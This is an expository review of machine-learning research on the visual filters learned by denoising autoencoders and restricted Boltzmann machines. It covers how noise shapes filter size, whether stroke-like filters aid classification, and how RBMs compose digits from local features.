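Networks of 50, 100 and 200 units learned similar filters when trained with salt-and-pepper or masking noise, so the number of units does not explain the edges. Adding noise makes even a network small enough to learn blobs learn edges instead. The amount of noise matters, since networks trained with weak Gaussian noise had filters like those of an ordinary autoencoder. It is harder to tell how much the type of noise matters, because the published pictures are of filters learned with 10% salt-and-pepper noise and 55% masking noise, which differ in amount as well as type.

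The most informative result is that weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, never produced an edge detector at strengths from 0.0001 to 1. A 1995 theorem by Christopher Bishop had encouraged the idea that training on noisy inputs does much the same thing as weight decay. Vincent and colleagues object that for nonlinear networks the theorem holds only when the noise is very small, and their filters support this objection.

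For linear networks, however, the old idea is nearly right. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, worked out what such a network learns along each principal component of the data. If the images have variance λ in that direction and the noise has variance ε, the trained network reproduces a fraction

λ / (λ + ε)

of what it receives. With ε = 1, a direction of variance 4 comes through at 0.8 of its strength, and a direction of variance 0.25 at 0.2. Weight decay of strength γ gives 1 − γ/λ instead, or nothing at all if γ exceeds λ. Setting γ to 0.8 matches the noise in the first direction but wipes out the second. Pretorius and colleagues therefore describe noise as a weight decay that adapts to the variance of each direction.

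This difference disappears on whitened data, because every direction has the same variance and a single γ matches the noise in all of them. A linear network trained on whitened patches would learn the same mapping with either method, and neither method would favour edges, because the filters can be recombined without changing that mapping. The contrast that Vincent and colleagues saw on whitened patches must therefore depend on the nonlinearity of their networks.

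*Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) offers part of an explanation by approximating the effect of weak Gaussian noise as a penalty on the weights. For tied weights, this penalty grows with the dot products between different filters, and units contribute most to it when their inputs fall on the steep part of the sigmoid. The penalty therefore discourages filters from overlapping, whereas weight decay only shrinks each filter and does not penalize two filters for being identical. But the approximation is only good for weak noise, and the edges appeared when the noise was strong.

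### Digits: from grey patches to strokes

In the digit experiment, Vincent and colleagues trained several denoising autoencoders on whole MNIST images, with masking ranging from none to 50%. All the networks started from the same random weights, so readers can compare the same unit across noise levels.

Without masking, most filters are almost uniform grey patches, much as they were before training, and a few are small ink blobs. This is expected if a network with many units can reconstruct digits well enough while barely changing most of its filters. At 25% masking, many more filters have visible structure. At 50%, there are oriented strokes and larger shapes such as loops.

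Vincent and colleagues write that filters often seem to "grow" from random to blob to stroke. The growth appears across separate networks, each trained at a different noise level, and not over the course of training. The units being compared shared a starting point, and the larger pattern often has about the same position and orientation as the smaller one, which supports the description. Both papers show enlarged filters for two units at 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% masking, but neither reports how many units follow the progression.

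The researchers also sorted the filters by eye. In 2008 they called the largest ones "full character detectors", but in 2010, for an experiment of the same design, they called them detectors of character parts. The change matters because a filter that covers a whole numeral and one that covers a loop would support quite different claims about what the network has learned. A count, or a measurement of length and width, would have shown which description was right.

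Poole and colleagues later trained networks of 250 units on 10,000 digits with Gaussian noise added to the pixels, and again the filters covered larger structures as the noise increased. Adding noise to the outputs of the hidden units, for instance by switching units off at random (dropout), also produced larger filters, which resembled long strokes or segments of digits.

Geras and Sutton (2014), in *Scheduled denoising autoencoders*, compared features by how units responded to images, without judging pictures of the filters. They trained networks of 2,000 units on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with masking from 10% to 70%. They recorded each unit's response to every image, then looked for the unit in other networks with the most similar responses. When they trained a second network at 10% masking from a new random start, 1,247 of its 2,000 units had their closest match in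 the first 10% network and only 7 in the 70% network. In a second network trained at 70% masking, 813 units had their closest match in the first 70% network and 25 in the 10% network. The noise level therefore affects what the units respond to.

### Why heavier damage calls for larger filters

Vincent and colleagues expected the filters to grow. They argue that when more pixels are missing, the network has to rely on dependencies over longer distances and combine evidence from more pixels.

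A short pen line shows how this works. Take five pixels in a row, and suppose the task is to restore the middle one from a weighted sum of all five. Ink has value 1, and paper and missing pixels have value 0. Pen lines bend and end, so if one pixel has ink, suppose that the next one along has ink 80% of the time, and the one after that 64% of the time. If each pixel goes missing with probability ν, the weights w with the smallest squared error satisfy

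(νI + (1 − ν)C) w = c.

Here I is the identity matrix, the entry of C for two pixels d steps apart is 0.8^d, and c is the middle column of C. The solutions are:

| Pixels missing | Two steps before | One step before | Middle pixel | One step after | Two steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
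| 50% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

With no damage, the best filter copies the middle pixel. At 10% damage it is a small blob, and at 50% most of its weight lies outside the middle pixel. If a five-pixel line is missing its middle pixel, the 10% filter restores that pixel to only 0.31, while the 50% filter restores it to 1.03. But the wider 50% filter overshoots to 1.65 when nothing is missing, and it would also spread ink past the end of a line, so a narrow filter is better when damage is light.

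This calculation explains why filters become larger but not why they become long and thin, because it considers only one line in one direction. In real digits, pen lines cross a given pixel at many angles. The best single weighted sum has to work for all these angles, so it would be a larger round blob. To do better, a network needs separate units for separate directions, and a nonlinearity so that each unit responds mainly when several pixels along its own direction have ink.

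Experiments on photographs support the claim about filter size. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* describes much larger networks trained to remove noise. They receive a patch of 39 × 39 pixels and restore only the 17 × 17 pixels in the middle. With weak Gaussian noise (σ = 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), nearly all the first-layer filters concentrate on this central area. With strong noise (σ = 75), the filters also use pixels further out.

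Measurements of the quality of the restored images agree with the pictures of the filters. At σ = 10, a network with an input patch of 21 × 21 pixels did better than one with 39 × 39, but at σ = 25, 50 and 75 the network with the larger patch did better. The networks also differed in the number of units and the size of the restored area, so this is not a clean test of patch size.

Extreme damage may leave only whole-image averages worth learning. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to name digits after replacing most of the pixels with random values but keeping the labels correct. Networks trained with 80% of each image replaced still classified roughly 70% or more of clean test images correctly. At around 90%, their accuracy was close to that of a simple rule that picks the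 class whose average picture is most similar to the image. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive the same rule mathematically for very wide networks.

These networks were trained with labels, so the result does not apply directly to autoencoders. But it makes the "full character detectors" of 2008 less surprising, because when each pixel is unreliable, a template that covers the whole digit uses all the available evidence.

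### Did the better-looking filters help?

Vincent and colleagues wanted features that were good for classification, so they tested how well theirs worked. They trained one denoising autoencoder, used its output on clean images as the training data for a second, and did the same for a third. Then they added a classifier on top and trained the whole stack with labels. For comparison, they built stacks of ordinary autoencoders the same way. The table gives the percentage of test images each stack misclassified, with 95% confidence intervals, and the amount of masking that worked best on separate validation images.

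| Task | Ordinary | Denoising | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 ± 0.23 | 1.28 ± 0.22 | 25% |
| MNIST, fewer training images | 3.46 ± 0.15 | 2.84 ± 0.15 | 10% |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 ± 0.27 | 9.53 ± 0.26 | 25% |
| Digits over photographs | 23.00 ± 0.37 | 16.68 ± 0.33 | 25% |
| Rotated digits over photographs | 51.93 ± 0.44 | 43.76 ± 0.43 | 25% |
| Tall or wide rectangles | 2.41 ± 0.13 | 1.99 ± 0.12 | 10% |
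| Convex or concave shapes | 18.41 ± 0.34 | 19.06 ± 0.34 | 10% |

Denoising clearly helped on most of these tasks, with a large gain of eight percentage points on rotated digits set against photographs. On standard MNIST, the difference was 12 test digits out of 10,000, well within the margin of error. The ordinary autoencoders scored slightly better on the convex shapes, though Vincent and colleagues do not count that difference as significant.

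The networks with better-looking filters usually classified better, but this doesn't show that the filters were the reason. Noise affected the training of all three layers, and the pictures show only the first. The final training with labels then changed the weights again. MNIST, the dataset behind the pictures of blobs and strokes, is also one of the tasks where the improvement in classification is too small to be sure of.

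The masking levels also make it harder to credit the stroke filters for the model's performance. On three of the seven tasks in the table, the best masking level was 10%, where the filters are less developed than at 25% or 50%. The main comparison did not include 50%, the level with the most impressive filter pictures.

Vincent and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they trained ordinary autoencoders on noisy images, with the noisy image itself as the target. This helped much less than denoising and sometimes hurt performance, so the benefit comes from having to restore the clean image. In the second, they gave the output of the first denoising layer to a linear classifier, without training the layer further. The classifier's error on MNIST was 1.49%, compared with 5.33% on raw pixels. With random weights instead of learned ones, performance got worse from layer to layer. The learned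 weights are therefore useful, but neither control separates the effect of a filter's visible shape from the effects of everything else that training changes.

Poole and colleagues obtained a somewhat larger gain on MNIST with a single layer of 2,000 units. After ordinary fine-tuning with labels, a plain autoencoder made 164 errors on the test set and a denoising autoencoder made 145. Adding dropout to the hidden units, which favours large strokes, reduced the errors to 138, but adding Gaussian noise to those units instead raised the errors to 159.

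Geras and Sutton's results on CIFAR-10 are evidence against judging a network by how its filters look, because the most attractive filters did not come from the most accurate network. Their 2,000-unit networks had many noisy-looking filters and very few edge detectors at 10% masking, and more varied edges at 70%. But classification was best at 40% masking with 1,000 units, 30% with 2,000 and 10% with 5,000. The 5,000-unit network at 10% had the lowest error of all those trained at a single noise level, 38.64%.

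A mixture of small and large features did help. Geras and Sutton started training with more masking and then reduced it in steps. With 2,000 units, the best schedule went from 70% down to 15% and lowered the error from 41.95% to 40.1%. With 5,000 units, the best schedule began at only 20% and lowered the error to 36.77%, while starting at 70% did not beat the best fixed level. In a 2,000-unit network that went from 70% to 10%, most features resembled those from networks trained with 10% to 40% masking, but some matched those from 60% and 70%. Increasing the masking during training gave no improvement, so in this experiment, at least, the network had to learn the large features first.

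### What else the noise changes

Burger and colleagues also studied a network with one hidden layer of 2,047 units, which is effectively a denoising autoencoder. Some of its filters look noisy, partly because they have the least contrast and the display scales each filter separately to make it visible. These filters differ in their average weights, and Burger and colleagues interpret them as detectors of overall brightness.

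The same scaling hides how long the filters are, that is, how large their weights are. The network needs long filters to remove noise. Its units use the tanh function, which resembles a sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. If noise raises the input to a unit from 0 to 1, the output jumps from 0 to 0.76, but if it raises the input from 3 to 4, the output only moves from 0.995 to 0.999. Noise therefore barely changes strong responses, which long filters produce. When Burger and colleagues fed in pure noise, the output was less noisy than the input with the tanh step in place, but noisier without it.

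As a result, most units in the trained network are almost always close to −1 or 1. Burger and colleagues also trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer probability model, on patches of the same size. Its filters looked much like the network's, but its activity was sparse, with most units close to zero. Two models with similar-looking filters can thus encode an image in quite different ways.

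The type of noise also affects the filters. With salt-and-pepper noise, many filters concentrated on long edges. A network trained to remove horizontal stripes often had filters with horizontal stripes, although photographs contain no such pattern. These filters serve to cancel the noise, so it would be a mistake to take them for the building blocks of photographs.

Adding hidden layers made the first-layer filters harder to interpret. With two hidden layers, many filters looked noisy or had no recognizable pattern, and with four they looked noisier still. Yet the two-layer network removed noise better than the one-layer network, and the four-layer network did better still. The patterns that the last layer adds to the output still looked like clean Gabor functions and dots.

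Burger and colleagues then tested which filters mattered in their best network, which has 3,072 units in its first layer. In each round they kept a new set of 1,500 filters and replaced each of the others with a uniform patch of the same average weight. They measured the quality of the restored images and credited the result to the filters they had kept. The filters with the best average results over many rounds seemed to respond to large, clear structures, and those with the worst looked noisier.

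This is consistent with the finding about extra layers. Clear-looking filters tend to be more useful than noisy-looking ones in the same network, but a network with a noisier-looking first layer can still be better than another because its later layers make up the difference. The test of individual filters is the more direct evidence because it involves changing the weights. However, Burger and colleagues judged the filters' appearance by eye and give no figures for how much the best and worst differed.

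A network can also denoise well without noisy-looking filters. *Gabor is Enough* (Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang, 2022) forced every filter of a denoising network to be an exact Gabor function. The network came close to the best results of comparable networks while using a fraction of their parameters.

In some designs, the filters hardly affect the error. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) analyses a denoising autoencoder with an extra connection that passes the damaged image straight to the output. For large inputs, the biggest term in the error depends on the strength of this connection and the noise level, but not on the filters.

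### Masked-image models today

The masked autoencoder, a direct descendant of masking noise, is a much larger network that learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. Researchers tend to examine its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each patch, rather than its first-layer filters. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) finds that embeddings from the last layer group patches by texture and colour. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) follows the embeddings through all 12 layers of the encoder.

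Papers still occasionally include pictures of the first layer. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, 2025) shows the leading principal components of the first-layer filters in vision transformers, the type of network that most masked-image models use. Each picture is therefore a blend of many filters and may not resemble any of them. The pictures look different for networks trained without labels by DINOv2 and networks trained with labels by DeiT III.

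In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) more carefully tested the idea that damage forces a network to gather evidence from further away, though they show no filter pictures. They kept the number of hidden patches constant and changed only their arrangement. Their main model predicts the features that a slowly updated copy of its own encoder computes for the hidden patches, rather than the pixels. They trained it on photographs from 100 classes, then measured how well a linear classifier could use what the model had learned.

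The classifier was right 40.8% of the time when the hidden patches were scattered at random and 64.3% of the time when they formed four solid blocks. Long strips one patch high hide as much of the image as the blocks and are just as continuous, but accuracy with them was 40.3%. Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that every part of a strip lies next to something visible, so a network can fill it in by smooth interpolation. The middle of a block is too far from any visible patch for that.

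Models trained to restore pixels, which are closer to the denoising autoencoder, were less sensitive, scoring 52.9% for strips, 55.1% for random patches and 59.8% for four blocks. The direction is the same, though, which suggests that the original argument should consider the distance to the nearest useful evidence as well as how much of the image is missing. In the digit experiments, masking removed single pixels at random. Even at 50% masking, a pixel and all eight of its neighbours have only a 1 in 512 chance of all being missing, so a unit seldom had to rely on distant pixels. If Xie and Alanwar are right, masking solid squares of the same total area should produce larger filters, which would be easy to check on MNIST.

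*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) suggests one way short oriented filters can deal with long lines. It adds learned connections between the units of a sparse coding model. These connections tend to link elements that lie along the same line, so activity can spread from one piece of a contour to the next. The model removes noise far better than standard sparse coding and about as well as deep diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. Its long-range evidence comes from the connections between units, which can't be seen in a picture of any single filter.

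## Restricted Boltzmann machines on digits: are the features really strokes?

A denoising autoencoder learns stroke-like filters from handwritten digits only when researchers damage the training images. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) learns small, local filters from the same digits without damaged images or a penalty on activity. Researchers have also compared these filters to pen strokes, and the similarity may go beyond shape, because an RBM can generate digits, apparently by combining the strokes it has learned.

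### Energy and training

An RBM assigns a probability to every combination of pixel values v and hidden unit values h, which are all 0 or 1 in the basic version. Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, give each combination an energy,

E(v, h) = −Σⱼₖ Wⱼₖhⱼvₖ − Σₖ cₖvₖ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ,

and make its probability proportional to e^(−E). Wⱼₖ is the weight between unit j and pixel k, and c and b are the biases of the pixels and units. A positive weight lowers the energy when both ends are on, which makes that combination more likely.

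The model has no links inside a layer. Once the pixels are fixed, the hidden units are independent of each other, and the reverse also holds:

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = sigmoid(bⱼ + Σₖ Wⱼₖvₖ)

p(vₖ = 1 | h) = sigmoid(cₖ + Σⱼ Wⱼₖhⱼ)

The first line is the same calculation as in an autoencoder's encoder. The second uses the same weights in the other direction, so a unit's filter is also its component. However, the components add up inside the sigmoid rather than in the image. Suppose a pixel has a bias of −3, which gives it a 5% chance of being on. One active unit with a weight of 3 raises the chance to 50%, a second raises it to 95%, and a third to 99.8%. Overlapping features therefore behave a little like ink, which changes a line less and less as you go over it again. An active unit with a weight of −3 cancels one of the others.

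Training adjusts the weights to make the training images more probable. For each weight, the exact gradient is the difference between two averages of hⱼvₖ, one with the pixels set to training images and one over everything the model might generate. The second average requires a sum over far too many combinations. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002, replaces it with a short random simulation:

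1. Set the pixels to a training image v⁰ and calculate each unit's probability of being on.
2. Switch the units on or off at random with those probabilities.
3. Draw a new image v¹ from the units in the same way.
4. Calculate the units' probabilities again, this time from v¹.
5. Change each weight by ε[p(hⱼ = 1 | v⁰)v⁰ₖ − p(hⱼ = 1 | v¹)v¹ₖ], where ε is the learning rate.

If the redrawn images have the same statistics as the originals, the changes cancel out on average. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (Decelle and Furtlehner, 2020) explains that the simulation in this method never gets far from the training images, so the model may assign quite wrong probabilities elsewhere. A variant called persistent contrastive divergence continues each simulation from where the previous update left it.

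### Local filters, with and without a generative model

Larochelle and colleagues trained an RBM and an ordinary autoencoder on MNIST, each with 250 hidden units. They trained both for 40 passes through the data at the same learning rate, and the autoencoder had tied weights. The published pictures show a random subset of each network's filters before any training with labels. Weights below −3 are black and weights above 3 are white.

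Both networks learned local filters, but the autoencoder also learned filters with rapidly alternating weights spread over the whole image. The lecture slide *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units* likewise describes "mostly local features".

These autoencoder filters have more structure than the mostly grey ones Vincent and colleagues got from an autoencoder trained without noise. The filters must therefore also depend on details such as the number of units and the length of training.

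The autoencoder's filters may be spread out because its objective differs from the RBM's. An autoencoder has to reproduce every pixel, whether or not the other pixels predict it. An RBM needs hidden units only to model dependencies between pixels, because its biases can already represent how often each pixel is on. Larochelle and colleagues point out that if all pixels were independent, a well-trained RBM could ignore its input. They do not connect this to the filters, but fine, image-wide patterns are more useful in a network that has to reproduce every detail than in one that can ignore such detail.

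The RBM's filters were tidier than the autoencoder's, and a stack of RBMs also classified digits slightly better. Larochelle and colleagues stacked three RBMs, and separately three autoencoders, then trained each stack with labels. The RBM stack misclassified 1.20% of the MNIST test digits and the autoencoder stack 1.41%, a difference they consider significant. But the networks they tested had 500 units in the first layer, so they are not the networks shown in the published pictures.

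Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that spread-out filters are a defect. When they trained each layer with the sum of the contrastive divergence and reconstruction error gradients, the test error fell to 1.09%. On six further splits of the data, this combination beat the RBM stack by an average of about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the autoencoder's objective therefore improved the RBM, even though that objective produces messier filters on its own.

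### Other pixel distributions and other grey scales

A binary RBM can handle the grey pixels of MNIST only by treating each shade as the probability that the pixel is on. Larochelle and colleagues also tried two models of continuous pixels. In both, a pixel's distribution depends on its total input a, the sum of its bias and the weights from active units:

- A Gaussian pixel can take any value, and its average is proportional to a.
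- A truncated exponential pixel stays between 0 and 1, with a probability density proportional to e^(ax). Its average is 1/(1 − e^(−a)) − 1/a.

On the same digits, the truncated exponential model learned filters that the paper calls "strikingly different" from those of the binary model. Many of its weights were also much larger, so the paper shows these filters twice, once with black and white at ±3 and once at ±30. It shows the Gaussian model's filters at ±3 and ±10.

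The weights probably grew because truncated exponential pixels need stronger inputs than binary pixels to get close to black or white. By the formula for the average, an input of 3 gives a binary pixel an average of 0.95 but a truncated exponential pixel only 0.72. The truncated exponential pixel needs an input of about 21, seven times as strong, to reach 0.95. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so the model needs these stronger inputs to produce them. This explains the size of the weights but not their arrangement.

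Two accurate pictures of the same filter can look like different features if they use different grey scales. For example, a filter might have a bar of nine pixels in which the middle pixel has a weight of 25 and the other eight have a weight of 5, with zeros everywhere else. If the grey scale runs from −3 to 3, all nine pixels are pure white and the filter looks like a stroke. If it runs from −30 to 30, the middle pixel is nearly white and the rest of the bar is only slightly lighter than the background, so the filter looks like a small blob.

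To test whether the distribution assumed for the pixels matters for classification, Larochelle and colleagues used a harder task, digits on top of pieces of photographs. They trained stacks of three RBMs with 2,000 units each and changed only that distribution.

| Pixel distribution | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10.50% | 20.29% |
| Gaussian | 0% | 21.36% |
| Truncated exponential | 0% | 14.34% |

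The truncated exponential version's error was six percentage points lower than the binary one's, about as large an improvement as Vincent and colleagues got from denoising on this task. The filters in the pictures were learned from plain MNIST digits, and Larochelle and colleagues show none from the networks in the table, so we can't tell whether different filters explain the difference in error.

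Decelle and Furtlehner warn that coding MNIST pixels as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 dramatically affects how an RBM learns. An RBM can represent exactly the same distributions with either coding, because rescaling the weights and shifting the biases converts one version into the other. The coding therefore affects which solution the training finds.

### How an RBM assembles a digit

The main evidence for strokes comes from Tubiana and Monasson's *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2017), a study of how RBMs generate digits. They converted MNIST to black and white and trained an RBM with 400 hidden units by persistent contrastive divergence. Its hidden units were rectified linear, so their most likely output is zero up to a threshold and then grows linearly with the input. After training, each filter had positive and negative weights concentrated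 in a small part of the image, and Tubiana and Monasson wrote that the features "look like elementary strokes".

They also measured how concentrated the weights were. For a filter with N weights, they calculated

p = (Σᵢ wᵢ²)² / (N Σᵢ wᵢ⁴)

and averaged the result over all filters. For the weights 1, 1, 0, 0, the squares and the fourth powers each sum to 2, so p = 2² / (4 × 2) = 0.5, which is the fraction of weights that are not zero. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, and the formula allows for this. The weights 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 give 0.27, close to the 0.25 of a filter with a single nonzero weight. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves p unchanged, so unlike a picture, it does not depend on a grey scale.

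At the start of training, every weight had the same size and a random sign, so p was 1. By the end, p had fallen to about 0.1, which corresponds to 78 of the 784 pixels, or the area of a square about nine pixels wide. The training objective did not reward small filters. But part of the fall comes from the margins of the image, which rarely contain ink. Tubiana and Monasson report that these margins connect to only a few hidden units.

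The weights that mattered also grew. In RBMs like this one, the squared weights of a filter typically sum to about 7. If that sum is spread over 78 pixels, a typical weight is 0.3, up from 0.01 at the start of training. On the ±3 scale that Larochelle and colleagues used for binary units, a weight of 0.3 would be hard to tell from mid-grey. Rectified linear units can work with small weights because their outputs can be much larger than 1.

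To count the features in a generated digit, Tubiana and Monasson used a similar ratio for the unit outputs, (Σh³)² / Σh⁶. The average was about 20. About 240 of the 400 units were silent, which leaves about 140 that were weakly active. Cubing the outputs keeps these weak units from adding much to the count. If 20 units had an output of 1 and 140 had an output of 0.2, the formula would give 22, but with squares in place of cubes it would give 32. "About 20 features" is therefore a reasonable summary, although no sharp line separates the features that make up a digit from the rest.

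Different sets of features produce different versions of the same numeral, including some that are missing from the training images but closely match test digits. Exchanging a few features at a time can also turn one numeral into another, with well-formed but ambiguous digits in between. These results are stronger evidence that the model works by combining parts than the filter pictures are.

### Why small features combine

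Tubiana and Monasson explain this behaviour with a simplified RBM whose weights are random. Each weight is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise positive or negative with equal chance and always the same size. Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017) explain the theory more informally in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*. Depending on p, the thresholds, the pixel biases and the ratio of hidden units to pixels, the model can work in one of three ways:

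- One global pattern: a single unit is strongly active, and the image is essentially a copy of its filter.
- Many weak features: all the units are slightly active, and no filter is recognisable in the image.
- A combination: many units are strongly active, though still a small share of the total, and each supplies part of the image.

Small features can be combined because they overlap little. If every filter covers the whole image, two random filters differ on about half the pixels, so an image can match only one of them well. If each filter covers 10% of the pixels, two filters overlap on about 1% of the image, or eight pixels, and both can be active with little conflict.

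The remaining units still add a little noise to every pixel, and with enough of them the noise can obscure the active features. A high threshold prevents this by turning off units whose filters match the image only by chance.

According to the theory, the number of strongly active features should be inversely proportional to p, so halving the size of the features should double the number that are strongly active. To check this, Tubiana and Monasson trained about a hundred RBMs on MNIST with penalties that made the weights sparser. The number of active features followed the prediction over a tenfold range of p.

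The kind of penalty also affected the filters. With the standard ℓ1 penalty, some units lost all their connections while others hardly changed. A penalty that was stronger for units with large weights gave the same overall sparsity (average p of about 0.036) but spread it more evenly over the units.

The theory also takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. The nonzero weights of its random filters are scattered across the image, yet these filters still combine as the theory describes. Shuffling all the pixels would leave the measured p unchanged, so neither the theory nor p can distinguish a pen stroke from a round blob or a set of scattered dots. The evidence that the filters are shaped like strokes is a handful of pictures, and the main figure shows four filters out of 400.

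### What a pen does and the features do not

Every feature that Tubiana and Monasson describe has negative weights as well as positive ones. When the RBM generates a digit, the negative weights make ink less likely, so an active feature can suppress ink that other features make likely, whereas a pen can only add ink. When the RBM is given a digit, they make the unit respond less if there is ink on the pixels they cover. A filter with a light bar and dark flanks therefore responds best to a piece of line with blank paper on both sides. Such a filter is useful for recognising thin lines, but it is closer to an edge detector or a Gabor filter than to a pen stroke.

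In binary RBMs, such as the first one that Larochelle and colleagues trained, even the sign of a filter is arbitrary. Swapping the on and off states of a unit with filter w and bias b leaves the probability of every image unchanged if the filter becomes −w, the unit's bias becomes −b, and w is added to the pixel biases. A white stroke on a grey background then becomes a black one, and the unit is on when it would previously have been off. Both versions are the same model of digits, but only one looks as if it draws strokes. Rectified linear units do not allow this swap, so the sign of a filter is not arbitrary in the network of Tubiana and Monasson.

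RBMs with different weights can define the same distribution over images. When they do, their weights imply the same interactions between pixels, so *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) compares networks by those interactions.

The ambiguity is even greater with linear hidden units, because the distribution depends on the filters only through sums of products of their weights. Cocco and colleagues note that rotating the whole set of filters leaves these sums unchanged. A set of local filters and a set of spread-out ones can therefore give the same distribution. RBMs with linear hidden units also fit MNIST less well than nonlinear ones.

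The number of strong features doesn't match pen strokes either. People write most numerals in one or two continuous movements, while the RBM uses about 20 strong features. These features also seem too large to be short pieces of a movement. Ink covers about 13% of an MNIST image, or roughly 103 pixels, so if 20 features divided the line between them, each would cover about five pixels. An average feature covers 78, and 20 of those have twice the area of the entire image. Unless the strongly active features are much smaller than average, they must overlap heavily, with many of them adding and removing ink in the same places.

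Cocco and colleagues use "strokes" more loosely, to mean small parts of digits. The word is fair in that sense, because the filters are local and the model combines them into digits. It is misleading only if readers take it to mean that the RBM has recovered the movements of handwriting.

Tubiana and Monasson do not compare their features with recordings of pen movements, which would directly test whether the features are strokes. A tablet can record the pen's position over time, and the trained RBM can be given the image of the finished digit. If the features are pieces of pen movements, the positive part of each active feature should follow a single stretch of the pen's path. A feature that fits the crossing in the middle of an 8 would fail this test, because the pen passes there at two separate moments.

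An easier check would be to train the same RBM on printed numerals in a thin typeface. If it learned much the same features, they would reflect thin lines in general rather than handwriting in particular.

### RBMs on small photographs

RBMs can learn edges from photographs, but they are harder to train on them. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) lists RBMs among the models that tend to learn weights spanning the whole input. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes early attempts that fit that description. Two other groups had trained similar models on small colour photographs and got noisy global filters, uniform filters, or filters that copied single pixels.

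Krizhevsky first trained a model with Gaussian pixels and 8,000 hidden units on two million whitened photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The filters had no recognisable structure. He suspected that the model was wasting its units on fine noise, so he removed the 1,000 principal components with the least variance, out of 3,072. Removing them did not visibly change the photographs or improve the filters.

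Smaller images did help. Krizhevsky cut each photograph into 25 overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels and added a shrunken copy of the whole picture. He then trained a separate RBM with 300 units on each of these 26 images, and the RBMs learned edge detectors.

When he merged them into one network of 7,800 units connected to the full image, most filters did not change. Some filters from the shrunken pictures had been noisy and global, and these turned into new local filters. Later, with faster software, he trained 10,000 units directly on full-size whitened photographs and got similar edge filters. An RBM trained on photographs can therefore learn local filters instead of global ones, though no experiment isolates what made the later attempt succeed.

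RBMs therefore learn pieces of line from digits and edges from photographs, the contrast that Erhan and colleagues noted. The training images may not be the only cause, because the MNIST experiments also differ from Krizhevsky's in colour, whitening and the assumed pixel distribution. Larochelle and colleagues showed that changing the assumed distribution can change the filters even when the images stay the same.

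Krizhevsky first fixed the standard deviation of the Gaussian pixels at 69, the average in the unwhitened data. When he let the model learn this value instead, it fell to about 30 and the reconstruction error improved enormously, but the filters became noisier and more of them stayed as single points. He cautions that reconstruction error is a poor measure of how well an RBM matches the distribution of the images, so neither the error nor the appearance of the filters shows which model was better.

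### Do global patterns come before local ones?

Physicists have worked out why an RBM should learn broad patterns first. Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, start from very small weights. At that stage, in their simplified model, each filter w changes according to

dw/dt ∝ Cw,

where C contains the average product of every pair of pixels. The part of the filter that lies along a principal component with variance λ then grows in proportion to e^(λt). If the first component has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, the second has grown only about threefold by the time the first has grown a hundredfold. Because the leading components of images are usually broad and smooth, all the filters begin to resemble the same broad pattern, some in positive and some in negative form.

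Bachtis and colleagues illustrate this with data that cluster around two overlapping patterns and their negatives. The model first learns what the two patterns have in common, which divides the data into two groups. It later learns how the patterns differ, which splits each group in two.

To follow this process in trained networks, they broke down the weight matrix into singular vectors, perpendicular patterns that can be mixed to make every filter. Each pattern has a singular value that measures its strength. On MNIST, the singular values rose one after another, and the model's distribution began to split along a new direction whenever one reached about 4.

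Toledo-Marin, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs*, trained five RBMs at each of four sizes, from 500 to 3,000 hidden units, on MNIST. The singular vectors start out pointing in random directions and gradually gain structure during training. According to the researchers, different directions come to capture features at different levels of abstraction, though not necessarily in order from global to local.

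In *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Di Sarra and Roudi (2026) calculated which interactions between pixels an RBM implies at the start of training, when its weights are random. With most types of hidden unit, interactions within small groups of pixels tend to be stronger than those within large groups; units with an exponential response are the exception. This fits the idea that RBMs start with simple statistics, but the calculation covers how many pixels interact, not how far apart they are, and it does not follow individual filters through training.

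A filter is a mixture of many singular vectors, and patterns that each cover the whole image can cancel everywhere except in one small area. A local filter therefore need not start as a global blob and then shrink, and the order in which the singular vectors appear does not determine how any one filter changes. Bachtis and colleagues also found, on human genome data, that the singular vectors match the principal components only for a while, then move away from them as the model learns better patterns. They call this a limitation of current theory, which covers the start of training better than the later stages, when filters could become local.

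The p that Tubiana and Monasson measured is a closer measure of how the filters themselves change. It fell as the weights went from covering the whole image to covering about a tenth of it. But p started at 1 because the initial weights were random noise of equal size, so its fall is not evidence of an early stage with smooth global patterns. They say it is an open problem how hidden units gradually extract features during training.

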